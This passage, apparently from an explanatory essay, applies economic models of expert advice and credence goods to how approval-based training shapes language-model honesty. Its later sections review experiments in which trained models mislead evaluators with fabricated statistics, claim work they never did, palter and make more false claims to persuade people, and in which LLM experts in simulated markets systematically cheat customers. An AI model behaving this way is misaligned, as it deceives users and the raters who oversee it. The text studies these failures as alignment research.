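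The expert cannot benefit from the rule by choosing a more unusual year than the true one. A false year may fail the test, which the true year always passes. Hörner and Onuchic prove that switching from the truth to another answer never helps the expert more than the same switch would help the guesser, and it would not help the guesser because all guesses win equally often.

The rater's error probability follows from the consistency test. A random guess passes with probability e − e²/3. She then picks it half of the time on average, so the probability that she picks the guesser is

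e/2 − e²/6.

With e = 0.6, she picks wrongly 24% of the time. She is certain of the truth whenever the guess fails the test, which happens with probability 1 − e + e²/3, or 52%. A rater whose recollection is never wrong by more than five years (e = 0.1) would pick wrongly 5% of the time and be certain 90% of the time.

People who already know more can therefore identify the truth more often from the same two answers. But hearing both answers reduces uncertainty more for the rater with the vaguer recollection. The average variance of her beliefs falls by 0.061 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.003 for the better-informed rater, who had little uncertainty to begin with.

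### Why the rater's choice matters

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the adviser's reward is the listener's opinion of him, so two equally credible advisers must earn the same reward. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a rater chooses between the advisers and can favor one even when their answers are equally credible. If developers let raters mark two answers as equally good and then reward both equally, they lose this advantage and bring back the incentive to pander.

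Hörner and Onuchic also prove that no other form of communication between the rater and the two speakers would help her identify the expert more often. When the expert tells the truth, the rater succeeds exactly when the guesser fails, so the rater and the guesser have directly opposed interests. Whatever procedure she designs, the guesser can claim to be the expert and answer as an expert might. In the founding-year example, he would still win at least 24% of the time, even if she could commit to her procedure in advance.

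This covers debates with any number of rounds. If the second speaker hears the first before answering and e is below 1/4, then in every equilibrium with a truthful expert, the rater is less likely to pick correctly than with simultaneous answers.

The result depends on the rater having to pick someone. Hörner and Onuchic note that if she could refuse both speakers, and commit to a rule for doing so, she could learn from them which one is the expert, since both know. For example, she could ask each speaker who the expert is and pick nobody if they disagreed. If the expert named itself, the guesser would not be picked whatever it said, so it would have no reason to lie (though no reason to be honest either). The result also assumes that neither speaker can prove anything, whereas some of the debate experiments described later let models quote evidence.

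### When fabricated answers become safer

In the basic model, the guesser's answers are on the whole no safer than true ones. Hörner and Onuchic predict that fabricated answers will become more moderate, and so more agreeable to the rater, in three situations.

The simplest case is when true answers are concentrated near the middle. If most companies of this kind date from around 1950 and very few from near 1900 or 2000, the guesser may stop guessing years near the ends of the range. Among the years it still uses, its guesses follow the same distribution as the truth.

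Suppose the rater initially thinks one chatbot is 60% likely to be the expert and the other 40%. If the favoured chatbot is guessing, it picks years only from the middle two-thirds of the century, about 1917 to 1983, whereas the other would use the full range. A trusted system should therefore produce less extreme fabrications than an unknown one. The rater's error probability falls from 24% to 21% because her initial opinion is useful information.

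In the third situation, the rater's recollection can be wrong by any amount, though large errors are rare. The guesser then gives every answer sometimes, but gives moderate ones more often than they are true. The rater knows this, so here she has a positive reason to favour the more unusual answer, unless her own recollection is close to the middle.

Researchers could test these predictions by changing the subject of the questions or what raters know about each chatbot, and checking whether the chatbot's errors move toward what raters already believed. The predictions may not apply when a rater judges one chatbot against a fixed alternative. Hörner and Onuchic find that a guesser in that position sometimes overuses unusual answers, because an unusual answer that fits what the rater knows is stronger evidence of expertise than a common one.

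### Whether side-by-side rating would work this way

The truthful equilibrium is only one of many. Another is babbling, and in a third the expert says only whether the company dates from before or after 1950, while the guesser picks one of the two at random. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the truthful equilibrium is best for the rater, but they don't show that training would reach it. A model that mostly answers truthfully before training at least starts nearer to it.

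The equilibrium also relies on raters favouring the unexpected answer when they can't decide, and real raters may do the opposite. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models preferred agreement on roughly a third of prompts, which suggests that many raters do. If raters always chose the more familiar of two consistent years, a chatbot that answered 1950 to every question of this kind would win 58% of its comparisons with a rival that always told the truth. Guessing would win more often than looking up the answer if 1950 won more than six in seven of its ties.

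Raters may also be worse at spotting experts than the theory assumes. Hörner and Onuchic cite an experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues in which many people failed to identify the expert when comparing expert advice with populist advice.

Developers could instruct raters to favour the less expected answer, but they would have to get the strength of the preference right. If unusual answers won every tie, a guess of 2000 would win 30% of the time, more than the 24% in equilibrium, and guessers would start to prefer extreme answers. Developers would also need to know which answers raters expect, which is easy when the answers are years on a line but hard when they are medical advice.

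The argument also requires the guessing chatbot's information to be a blurred version of the expert chatbot's. The expert can know less than the whole truth, and the guesser can know something, but Hörner and Onuchic say their argument no longer applies if each has independent, imperfect information. Two real chatbots may well each know things the other doesn't.

A larger difference is that, in standard RLHF, both answers usually come from the same model. It may look up the answer in one attempt and guess in the other, rather than always being an expert or a guesser. If raters behaved as they do in the truthful equilibrium, the looked-up answer would win 76% of such comparisons, so training would teach the model to look things up more often.

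If the model can't find the answer, both attempts are guesses, and the rater is wrong to assume that one comes from an expert. Favouring the less expected answer would then reward the wilder guess. The model would be most useful if it admitted that it doesn't know the year. But a rater looking for the informed chatbot would take that admission as proof that she should pick the other answer, so training would teach the model to guess.

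## Credence goods: advice whose quality never becomes visible

The rater in the founding-year example can at least test the two answers against a vague memory, but many people who pay for expertise have nothing to test it against. Someone whose car won't start can't tell whether it needs oil or a new engine, and after the repair knows only that it runs again. Economists who study credence goods ask which rules keep a seller honest when the customer can't judge the work.

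### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added credence goods, such as repair services, which buyers can't judge even after using them.

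Sellers seem to take advantage of this. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists use "credence goods" in two ways. Some mean goods whose buyer doesn't know what she needs but notices whether her problem goes away. Others mean goods whose buyer knows what she wants but never finds out whether she got it, such as organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. Advice about a frozen computer fits the first meaning. The advice about aspirin and ibuprofen combines both difficulties, because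 the user doesn't know which answer is right for her and won't notice if she gets the wrong one. The theory below assumes that customers notice failures, so it is too optimistic about questions like this.

### A seller who both diagnoses and treats

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and can't tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only minor problems, while an expensive one fixes both. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the customer decides whether to buy. The seller then diagnoses the problem without error, chooses a treatment and charges one of the two prices. In the simplest version, the diagnosis costs nothing.

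In the 2011 experiment's version of this model, half of the problems are major, and a solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. One treatment costs the seller 2 and the other costs 6. If the customer and seller don't trade, each gets 1.6.

The customer is dissatisfied only when she has a major problem and gets the cheap treatment. If the seller solves her problem, she can't tell whether a cheaper treatment would have been enough, and she may not know which treatment she received. This allows three abuses, which have rough counterparts in an AI assistant's answers.

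| Abuse | A mechanic | An assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Adds oil when the car needs a new engine | Gives a shallow answer and presents it as thorough |
| Overtreatment | Replaces an engine that only needed oil | Pads the answer to a simple question |
| Overcharging | Adds oil and bills for a new engine | Claims to have run searches or tests that never happened |

When the assistant wrongly reassures the user about aspirin, that is undertreatment, because the answer needed to consider timing and the type of aspirin. If the assistant also claims it just consulted the FDA's guidance when it hasn't, that is overcharging, because it gets credit for work it didn't do.

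The comparison has weaknesses. A mechanic chooses his prices, and a wary customer can compare them to work out what he has an incentive to do. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent to a price is the reward each kind of answer earns in training, which depends on raters who aren't trying to set incentives. Competition for customers can push a mechanic toward prices that make honesty worthwhile, but in training only the developer can adjust the rewards to do this.

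Another difference is that the mechanic saves 4 by skimping, whereas effort doesn't lower an assistant's reward in training unless the developer penalises long answers or computing time. An assistant can therefore pad its answers with little penalty, while fitting an unnecessary engine is expensive for a mechanic. The assistant may also have misjudged how much care a question needs, an error that the credence-goods model rules out by assuming a perfect diagnosis.

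### How liability and observable provision change the incentives

With no rules, a self-interested seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The customer expects this and knows the treatment will work half the time, so it is worth 5 to her on average. She gets 1.6 if she doesn't trade, so the most she will pay, in whole numbers, is 3. After the treatment's cost of 2, the seller would earn 1, which is less than the 1.6 he gets without trading, so the market collapses. Honest treatment would have created a surplus of 6 (10 minus an average cost of 4), while the two get a total of 3.2 without trading.

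In this model, liability means that the seller must solve the problem. He uses the cheapest treatment that works and bills for the expensive one every time. The customer accepts a price of up to 8, which leaves her 2, and he earns 4 on average. Liability prevents undertreatment but not overcharging. It also makes overtreatment pointless, since the seller can charge for the expensive treatment without paying to provide it. The overcharging here only moves money from the customer to the seller.

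*Observable provision* means that the customer can see which treatment she received, though not whether she needed it. For example, a mechanic might put the old parts in the boot of her car. He then can't bill for work he didn't do, but he can still do the wrong work. He will choose the treatment with the higher mark-up (its price minus its cost). The table shows the best he can do with each kind of price list when customers understand how he chooses.

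| Prices, cheap and expensive | Mark-ups | What the seller does | Customer's average payoff | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | Always provides the cheap treatment | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Always provides the expensive treatment | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 and 4 | Provides the right treatment | 2 | 4 |

The seller earns the most with equal mark-ups because customers will pay more when they expect the right treatment. If several sellers compete, they charge less, usually 3 and 7 in this example, but their mark-ups are still equal.

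At equal mark-ups, however, the seller earns the same profit whether or not he treats customers correctly, so the result depends on assuming that he does. It also requires that customers know his costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption, and that customers be alike. If some are more likely to have major problems, a monopolist who can offer several price lists sells honest diagnosis to the low-risk customers and gives the rest the expensive treatment whether or not they need it.

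If both rules apply, the condition on prices is weaker. Liability already prevents undertreatment, so the expensive treatment's mark-up only has to be no higher than the cheap one's.

### Making "I don't know" pay as well as a bluff

A developer could reward an honest "I don't know" highly enough that the assistant gains nothing by bluffing, which would be analogous to equal mark-ups. This is only an analogy, because nobody buys the admission and the developer sets its reward directly.

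Suppose raters check 10% of answers and approve those only if they are right. They approve 80% of the confident answers they don't check, whether true or false. An answer that is certain to be right then scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 on average. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If "I don't know" scores less than 0.75, training favours guessing. If it scores between 0.75 and 0.82, the model scores highest by answering when the answer is certain and saying "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess.

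Without checks, the model earns 0.80 for both known answers and guesses. To remove the gain from bluffing, "I don't know" must also earn at least 0.80, but then the model gains nothing by giving answers it knows. Like a seller with equal mark-ups, it has no incentive to be either honest or dishonest.

The analogy fails if false answers are more plausible than true ones. In the earlier toy model, raters who didn't check approved 70% of true answers and 90% of false ones. With 10% of answers checked, a known true answer earns 0.73, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns about 0.79. Any reward for "I don't know" high enough to discourage guessing would also stop the model from giving true answers. A suitable reward exists only if raters check more than one answer in six, the same threshold as before. The section on audits discusses scoring rules that provide a sounder basis for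 rewarding abstention.

### What people did in the experiment

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, who played for money. They ran 16 versions of the market, covering every combination of liability, observable provision, reputation and competition. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. The table shows the results without reputation or competition. The third column gives the gains over not trading, as a share of the maximum possible.

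| Rule | Customers who traded | Gains achieved | Undertreatment of major problems | Overcharging for minor problems | Customer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Observable provision | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible | 2.37 |

The theory was right about liability but wrong about two other results. It predicted no trade without rules, but nearly half of the customers bought. It also predicted that making provision observable would work as well as liability, but doing so made almost no difference. In both markets without liability, customers would have earned more by never buying, which paid 1.6.

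Even with neither liability nor observable provision, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round. Customers learned slowly, partly because those with minor problems never saw a failure. After a successful treatment, 57% of customers bought again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

Observable provision failed partly because sellers chose equal mark-ups only about 4% of the time. About 95% of price lists made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most popular prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. If the seller is honest, the seller and the customer each earn 3 on average at these prices, which looks fair. But the mark-ups are 4 and 2, so a self-interested seller always provides the cheap treatment, and the customer loses 1 on average.

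Sellers overtreated customers even when mark-ups were equal. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, but a customer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one. Sellers who posted these prices overtreated 38% of minor problems. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to sellers' dislike of earning less than the customer. Overtreating removes that gap at no cost to the seller. When both treatments are equally profitable, sellers choose between them for other reasons, some of which lead them to harm the customer.

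Liability leaves less room for such motives, because undertreatment is impossible and overtreatment costs the seller money. But customers paid more under liability, an average of 7.77 compared with 7.08 with no rules.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 paper opens with the advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced parts. In 2011, Dulleck and colleagues concluded that this can't be an effective remedy. A log of an assistant's searches is like those parts. A user could check it for claimed searches that never happened, but a user who doesn't know how many searches were needed still couldn't tell a careful search from a careless one.

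The experiment made liability absolute, which courts can't do (see the section on liability), and made every diagnosis correct. Dulleck and colleagues note that a liable seller who may be wrong has a reason to overtreat, and suggest this is one reason overtreatment seems to be a bigger problem in medicine than in their laboratory. A developer liable for missed dangers might similarly train an assistant to attach warnings to everything.

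*Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) studies experts who must solve the customer's problem but may mistake a mild problem for a serious one. If a third of problems are serious and experts misjudge a fifth of mild ones, an honest diagnosis of a serious problem is right only 71% of the time. A customer who later learned that her problem had been mild therefore couldn't be sure that the expert had lied. In the experiment, about 60% of experts who saw a mild problem exaggerated it, and about 5% never lied even when lying would have paid. Customers could refuse offers but accepted about 80% of the high-priced ones.

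### Reputation and competition

Some versions of the 2011 experiment let customers recognise sellers they had met before, and others let them choose among four sellers after seeing all their prices. The table shows how these changes affected the abuses and the share of possible gains achieved.

| Measure | Neither | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment, no rule | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
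| Undertreatment, observable provision | 60% | 38% | 53% | 36% |
| Overcharging, no rule | 88% | 62% | 79% | 62% |
| Overcharging, liability | 75% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| Gains achieved, no rule | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Gains achieved, observable provision | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Gains achieved, liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |

With no rules, reputation increased trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging, but didn't reduce undertreatment. Customers trusted sellers more, but this didn't raise their average payoff, which was 0.75 with reputation and 1.00 without it. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made customers too trusting.

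Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran found large benefits from reputation in markets for experience goods. Those markets are a special case of the credence-goods model in which every customer has a major problem. Customers therefore always notice cheating, and a seller who cheats quickly gets a bad reputation. In the 2011 experiment, by contrast, a seller who always provided the cheap treatment still satisfied every customer with a minor problem. An assistant that tells all users their medicines are safe to take together would likewise satisfy the many users whose medicines don't interact.

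Customers in the experiment also knew only their own history with a seller. Dulleck and colleagues leave open whether public records would work better. Users of an assistant could in principle pool far more experience than one customer has, but pooling helps only with failures that somebody notices.

Competition lowered prices by about 2 and increased trade, but with no rules it didn't make sellers more honest. Many customers chose the seller with the lowest price for the expensive treatment. Under liability, competition pushed sellers' earnings below what they would have earned by staying out of the market.

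### Language models as buyers and sellers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used the same treatment costs and benefits to compare people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Four experts competed for four customers in a single round. An expert without customers earned nothing, so theory predicted that even with no rules, experts would cut their prices to 3 and customers would buy. But when Claude played both roles, every customer bought with liability, and none bought in any simulation without it, whatever objective the experts had. Without liability, the experts' prices were too high and the customers expected fraud.

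Human customers were more trusting, and 66% of them approached a human expert when there were no rules. Their trust was partly justified, because only about 30% of the human experts planned to cheat at least one customer. In another part of the study, human customers faced copies of Claude instructed to maximise the expert's payoff. With no rules, only 44–50% of customers approached these experts, which always gave them the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Liability removed the difference in trust, with 77–78% of customers approaching either kind of expert.

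Equal mark-ups misled customers in this experiment. After Erlei gave Claude data from the human market, Claude set prices of 4 and 8 when provision was observable. At these prices the expert earns the same profit on either treatment and so has no reason to cheat, and 67% of customers approached Claude, about as many as approached human experts. But Claude provided the cheap treatment every time. Customers who bought could expect 1 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have got by staying out. They had relied on the theory's assumption that an indifferent expert is honest, which may hold less well for a language model than for a person.

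Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1 in every role and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. In single rounds with no rules, the market collapsed unless experts were instructed to maximise the two sides' total payoff. Those experts attracted almost every customer by charging ruinously low prices. When customers could see which treatment they received, they also bought from experts without a stated objective, although the prices gave those experts an incentive to undertreat. Liability again brought in every customer.

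Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers bought, even without liability. Customers looked mainly at how low the prices were and ignored what the mark-ups implied about the expert's incentives. When experts pursued their own payoff, almost all customers were buying by the fourth round, and the experts kept cheating them.

Reputation had inconsistent effects. With no rules and no stated objective, it raised a group's total income over the 16 rounds from 234 to 322. When experts were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it lowered income from about 15 to 10 per round. Customers in those groups earned 55 in total, less than the 102 they could have had by never buying. They could recognise a dishonest expert, but this didn't help them because they kept going back to the same one.

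### How much depends on the objective

The stated objective affected GPT-5.1's honesty far more than reputation or observable provision did. The table shows how often experts undertreated major problems over 16 rounds, with the 2011 student results for comparison. Experts competed in all of these markets.

| Expert | No rule | No rule, with reputation | Observable provision | Observable provision, with reputation |
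|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2011 | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The row without a stated objective is weak evidence that the model is dishonest by default. Its prompt still included an instruction to find a strategy for the game and a reminder that the model had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem. A model may well interpret this as a game about making money. As in *Truthful AI Advisors*, the incentives appeared only in the prompt, not in training.

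Objectives that sound benevolent can also leave some dishonesty unpenalised. In Erlei's simulations, experts who maximised total payoff overcharged 92% of the time under liability, because moving money from customer to expert doesn't change the total. Similarly, an assistant rewarded only for correct answers would have no reason to stop claiming it had done checks that it hadn't.

Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to Claude, and a large majority did. In half of the tasks, experts could choose Claude's objective, and a small majority of those who delegated chose fairness or total payoff over their own profit. In the market with no rules, 80% of customers approached an expert when they could see these choices, compared with 66% when they couldn't. Disclosure also reduced the share who chose an expert whose model was set to maximize the expert's profit from 53% to 11%, and the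 market's total income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. When every model had that objective, disclosure reduced the share of customers who approached an expert from 70% to 56%, which protected some of them from fraud.

Customers in the experiment could trust these disclosures because the researcher made them. Erlei warns that without regulation they would be cheap talk, since an expert with a selfish model would also call it generous. The prompt could specify a generous objective, the highest total payoff, because the rules of the game listed every payoff. Developers who want to train a model toward that objective would need a reward that measures whether the answer solved the user's problem, which neither the rater nor the user can see in the case of the advice about aspirin and ibuprofen.

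## What experiments on trained models have found

In the expert markets, the prompt only described the language models' incentives. To find out whether an approval reward causes drift, researchers have to train a model on one and compare the accuracy of its answers before and after training. Several teams have done this, using raters who differed widely in how much they could check.

### Three minutes with a long story

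Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic study of this kind with human evaluators. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model gets a question about a story, picks one of two answers and argues for it. The stories come from the QuALITY collection and average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other, the model writes a program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

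The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, in three settings. The first used a general reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The second used a task-specific reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about stories. In the third, the models wrote programs, and the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This was close to what the programmers in the pilot study had checked.

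People then judged answers to 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The 35 evaluators of the story task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each.

| Measure | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
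|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| False answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any setting. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. The second row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

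After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. They had the story, but its 5,000 tokens take roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so in the three minutes allowed they could perhaps check a quotation or two. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the reason, since they used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

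The original model also invented evidence, but clumsily, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently. Asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with fabricated statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its programs were also harder to read than the original model's. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, although that model's programs often failed the evaluator's first test.

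In the toy model of approval, training makes false answers more common. Here they stayed about as common but became more plausible, as in the earlier example where falsehoods that fool the rater replace cruder ones. This is still drift, because false answers won approval more often. If half of the answers about stories were wrong throughout, as guessing between two options would produce, the share that was both false and approved rose from about 23% to 35% under the general reward.

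Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness, using the answer key for stories and the full set of tests for programs. Correctness rose, and the models misled evaluators far less often. On the stories, their arguments were so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "not sure". This comparison supports the theory quite well because only the reward changed. But the answer-key reward did not depend on the arguments, so it did not train those models to be persuasive even when they were right.

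### The same task with the whole story

Other researchers later went through the code and found that the models, like the evaluators, lacked information. The reward models never saw the stories. Wen and colleagues' appendix is consistent with this, as it lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, it judged that about 86–88% did not.

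The model had so little information that it had mostly been guessing. It answered "B" 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning, and by the end of the critics' runs of the original training it gave the same letter for about 98% of questions. The reward model had no way to check anything, so it couldn't penalise this and could reward only how an argument sounded.

The critics then repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in their run of the original set-up it had slipped while the reward went up.

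These two runs are close to the contrast needed to test the theory. A reward model without access to the story can't distinguish an invented quotation from a real one, so training can only make answers more plausible. With access, it can distinguish some true arguments from false ones, so a model that has also read the story can get a higher reward by being right.

Unfortunately, the critics changed other things as well. They replaced Llama 2, which couldn't take in such long texts, with Llama 3.1. They asked the model to reason before answering, whereas previously it had answered first and then argued. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that matched the story from those that didn't.

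To separate the effects of some of these changes, the critics kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full text explains most of the gain in accuracy. But even with shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or the prompts. The critics didn't repeat the human study, so nobody measured whether the new model became more convincing, which it could have done even with accuracy near chance.

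They re-ran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programmers.

The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model so that it would stand in for people who don't have time to check a long text. They also said that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they never explicitly rewarded deception. The critics objected that the paper hadn't mentioned these choices.

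Both sides accept that optimising for human approval can teach a model to mislead people, but they disagree about whether this experiment resembled ordinary training. The critics have the stronger argument, because a developer who noticed that the model couldn't see the text it was answering questions about would normally fix that. The figures in the table probably overstate the effect of standard RLHF. They are more useful as evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to tell whether an answer is correct.

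### When claims stop following beliefs

An assistant that has the facts is closer to the informed adviser in the economic models. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such an assistant in a simulated shop. They borrow the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

The customer chooses between three products, sees only their prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The assistant can see some or all of the features. Liang and colleagues took models trained to maximise the customer's immediate satisfaction and tested them on three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature in one version, lacked it in another and had no entry for it in the third. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B said that this product had the feature.

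| What the assistant could see | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry for the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose the three cases are equally common. Before training, the assistant's information supported 73% of its claims that the feature was present. After training, it supported 39%.

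These rates imply that training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 6 when the product had the feature, 21 when there was no entry and 16 when the product lacked it. If the reward had favoured truth, the increase should have been largest when the product had the feature, but it was smallest. The customer couldn't check the feature and was happier to hear that the cheapest product had it, much as users who can't check an assistant's answer approve when it calls every pair of medicines safe.

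To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues compare what a model says with what it appears to believe. They estimate its belief p by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it gives to "true". Its claim y is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their *Bullshit Index* is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ · √( q(1 − q) ).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for asserted and denied statements, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of statements that the model asserts, and r is the correlation between belief and claim.

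Suppose a model gives five statements a 90% chance of being true and five others a 10% chance. If it asserts the first five and denies the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts the first five and three of the others, μ₁ is 0.6, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and q is 0.8, so the index is 0.5. If it denies the first five and asserts the rest, r is −1 but the index is again 0, because a model that consistently lies isn't indifferent to the truth.

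The index rose from 0.379 before training to 0.665 afterwards, but the models' estimated beliefs didn't deteriorate to match. After training, the models asserted many statements to which they gave a low probability, so they seem to have kept most of their knowledge and stopped reporting it. If so, making models more knowledgeable may not make them more truthful. A better reward could restore truthful answers fairly easily, however, since the model wouldn't have to relearn the facts. The probability of a multiple-choice answer is a crude measure of belief and might itself change with training.

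An answer can also mislead by *paltering*, which means saying something true to create a false impression, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. In Sobel's terms, this can deceive without being a lie. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the value of the customer's eventual choice. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after training, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after. A rater who checks only whether each sentence is true would approve most paltering, so this kind of checking could shift a model from lying to paltering.

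The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims. People hardly agreed about which answers contained paltering or the other kinds of misleading language (they scored between 0.03 and 0.18 on a standard measure where 1 is full agreement). A language model did the labelling, and it matched the majority of people 70–90% of the time. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop, at under 10% on both a broader set of advice scenarios and a set of political questions, so training on shoppers' satisfaction seems to have mainly affected the answers given to shoppers.

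### When persuasion is the goal

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models. Each model was instructed to persuade the person of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants reported their opinions before and after. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

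One way the researchers made the models more persuasive was a form of best-of-N selection. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and the chatbot used it to choose each reply from at least 12 drafts. With open models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations hardly changed their persuasiveness but raised accuracy by 4.89 points.

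Other changes reduced accuracy more. The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62% of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two.

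The study found some evidence against the idea that falsehoods persuade better than truths. A model told to make things up made more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the number of claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further change of 0.3 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. These combinations therefore produced about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 0.9 on average.

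This fits the toy model only in part, because there false answers earn no extra reward unless they are more plausible than true ones. The rise probably occurs because a model under pressure to produce many claims runs short of well-supported ones, and the reward does not discourage it from filling the gap with others. Checks would still help by penalizing careless claims. But drift may occur even if raters don't prefer falsehoods, as long as they reward something, such as detail, that is easier to supply without regard to truth.

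In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who read a pair of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts and chose the one they preferred. One training method used the winning messages, and the other also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions or news articles behind them, so it could not check claims directly. The table shows the share of messages that a separate model, GPT-4o, flagged as false or misleading.

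| Messages | Qwen, before | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, with comments | Llama, before | Llama, winners only | Llama, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

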